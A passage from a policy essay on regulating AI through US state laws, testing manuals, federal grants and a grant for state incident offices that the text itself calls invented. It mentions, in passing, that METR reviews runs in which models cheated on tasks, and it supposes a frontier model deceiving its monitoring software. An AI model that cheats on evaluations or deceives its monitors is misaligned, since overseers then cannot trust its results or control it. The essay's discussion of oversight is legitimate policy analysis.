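The best reply is to separate duties from methods. A law can require developers to test for certain dangers, publish the results and report incidents, while the testing methods go in a manual. Only the manual needs frequent revision, because duties such as reporting a stolen model make sense however capable the model is.

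Separating the manual from the law works only if the law automatically follows new versions of the manual, as the Texas law does with NIST's generative AI profile. Some state courts object to laws that adopt future versions of another body's text.

Keeping the manual up to date also costs money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. That is a tenth of the annual budget of CAISI, the federal AI testing center, for a set of tasks that might stay useful for a few months.

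Some fixed duties will also become outdated. The state laws identify frontier models by computing power, and Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to provide for replacing such measures as well as updating the numbers. Even a 72-hour reporting deadline could become too slow, since AI agents usually work several times faster than people. But the duties might need changing every few years instead of every few months.

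### 4. The jurisdictions control the thing being standardized

A highway department can adopt a new stop sign by buying one and bolting it to a post. A state cannot change an AI model in this way, because a private company owns the model and may have trained it in another state or country.

States control what companies may sell within their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed California to ban pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. A state could probably require safety tests for AI models sold there too, as long as Congress hadn't preempted the rule. Enforcement is harder. Under New York's law, the state's Department of Financial Services writes the detailed rules and would have to supervise software companies based in California.

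States have little control over open models, which anyone can download. Once someone in Nevada has downloaded a copy, the state cannot use a sales rule to recall it, and the developer may have no office or income there.

States have much more control over how people use AI than over the training of frontier models, since they run welfare offices, license hospitals and regulate insurers. The premise of state control therefore holds for AI use about as well as it did for roads, but it mostly fails for training.

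### 5. Compliance is easy to see

Drivers notice a missing stop sign, and a photograph of the empty post is good evidence in court, but an AI company's safety test can be inadequate without anyone outside the company noticing.

Suppose a developer publishes a framework promising to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, then reports that its latest model passed. The report would read the same even if the testers had no biologist, tested an earlier version, or left the safety filters on and so never found out what the model could do without them.

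| | Missing stop sign | Inadequate safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Who can notice | Anyone who drives past | Someone with access to the model, the test tasks and the records |
| Time needed to check | Seconds | Weeks |
| What an outsider sees | An empty post | A report that looks complete |
| How to fix it | Put up a sign | Design a better test, if anyone knows how |

Even for specialists, one routine measurement of a model takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The staff run each task six times, then look for runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones.

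Outside assessors may also be unable to publish what they find. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that the company had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, and also a safety concern for anyone worried about a race between developers. Naam nevertheless calls the redactions irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Whether or not the redactions were justified, readers have to trust METR. METR was assessing the speed of research rather than compliance with a law, but a safety audit would run into the same conflict over confidential evidence.

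A law that checks only whether a company has published a framework and filed its reports on time will get paperwork from everyone, including developers whose frameworks contain very little.

### 6. The funder wants the standard adopted

Congress tied highway money to a drinking age of 21 because it wanted every state to have that law, whereas the federal officials who have tried to use money to influence state AI laws wanted fewer such laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that in November 2025, a month before the president's order on broadband money, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws.

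The federal government has since become more interested in AI safety, though not in state standards. Bullock traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Senior officials who had dismissed such risks began to discuss licensing models before release, somewhat like the approval process for new drugs. After the voluntary reviews and export controls of June, the government may well want standards for frontier developers, but it would rather set them itself.

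The funder's support also has to last. A grant program that Congress created in 2027 would still be new when the next president took office in January 2029, and state officials who remember how Congress abandoned the helmet rule might wait to see whether the money continued.

### An illustrative grant: state AI incident offices

The following program, including its sums and dates, is invented. It would pay each state to run an office that collects reports of AI failures on a common form, the kind of standard for which uniformity has the clearest value.

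| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Money | $1 million a year for each state for five years, or $50 million a year in total |
| Condition | A state law that adopts the common form and accepts a copy of a report already filed in another state |
| The form | NIST writes it and updates the list of incident types every year |
| Deadline | October 1, 2029, two years after the first payment |
| Penalty | The state loses half the grant in the first year after the deadline and all of it after that |

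The grant should pass the tests in *Dole*. Congress would write the condition into the statute, and the condition would govern the offices the money paid for. The sum is far too small to coerce a state. West Virginia, for example, would risk about 0.005% of its yearly budget. Because any state could refuse the grant, Congress would not be commandeering the states.

The yearly updates are the legal weak point. If NIST had greatly expanded what states must collect by 2029, a state that accepted the money in 2027 could argue that it had received no clear notice. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the list's outer limits in the statute and letting states leave without repaying anything. But tighter limits would make the form slower to adapt to new kinds of failure.

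The common form would do little for frontier safety. If a large developer's model deceived its monitoring software, 50 offices would receive the same report and learn nothing by pooling them. The form would be more useful for failures in everyday use. Suppose 200 hospitals in 30 states use a program for sorting X-rays, and it starts missing pneumonia after an update. Each hospital may see only one or two cases and blame its own staff, but if the 30 state offices record the program's name and version in the same way, they could spot the pattern within weeks.

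States also have the authority to do this, because they can require the hospitals and agencies they license or run to file reports. Most of the form's contents are uncontroversial, such as the system, its version, the date and the harm. Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. If the form covered only injuries, it would leave out the near misses that give the earliest warning, but if it covered every wrong answer from a chatbot, the offices would get more reports than they could read.

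A federal lawyer could easily confirm that a state had passed the law and opened the office. But if the office received no reports, it would be hard to tell whether there had been no failures or nobody had reported them. In a close parallel from road safety, the federal government has paid an agency in every state since 1975 to record fatal crashes in a standard format. Those records are fairly complete because police investigate fatal crashes anyway. By contrast, a welfare applicant wrongly flagged by software may never learn that software was involved, and so may not report the error.

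The biggest obstacle is that the federal government, which would fund the grant, could also penalize a state for passing the law the grant requires. The hypothetical grant would bring Missouri $5 million over five years, while the state has about $900 million in broadband money at stake. Even if the office cost nothing to run, Missouri should refuse the grant if it saw more than about a 0.6% chance that the Commerce Department would treat the reporting law as "onerous" and withhold the $900 million. For the grant to work, Congress would have to exempt the required law from any such penalty.

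The money might also buy very little. A state could pass the law, appoint one official and spend the rest on equipment. The payments would end after five years, and states that had joined only for the money would have no reason to keep their offices open.

No bill in Congress appears to offer states money for AI incident offices. The closest existing program may be the computer security grants that Congress funded in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States had to submit a security plan and pass most of the money to local governments, so they shared a planning requirement but not a set of rules.

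Current AI proposals put the money into federal agencies. The bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2032, less than half the yearly cost of the invented grant. Roll Call reported that Representative Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee also approved a bill that would have NIST set up a program to track flaws in AI systems. This program is the nearest real counterpart to the common form, but reporting to it would be voluntary.

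The FRONTIER Act's design is better than the hypothetical grant for frontier incidents, because states that opted in would get the developers' reports without having to write a form or run an office to collect them.
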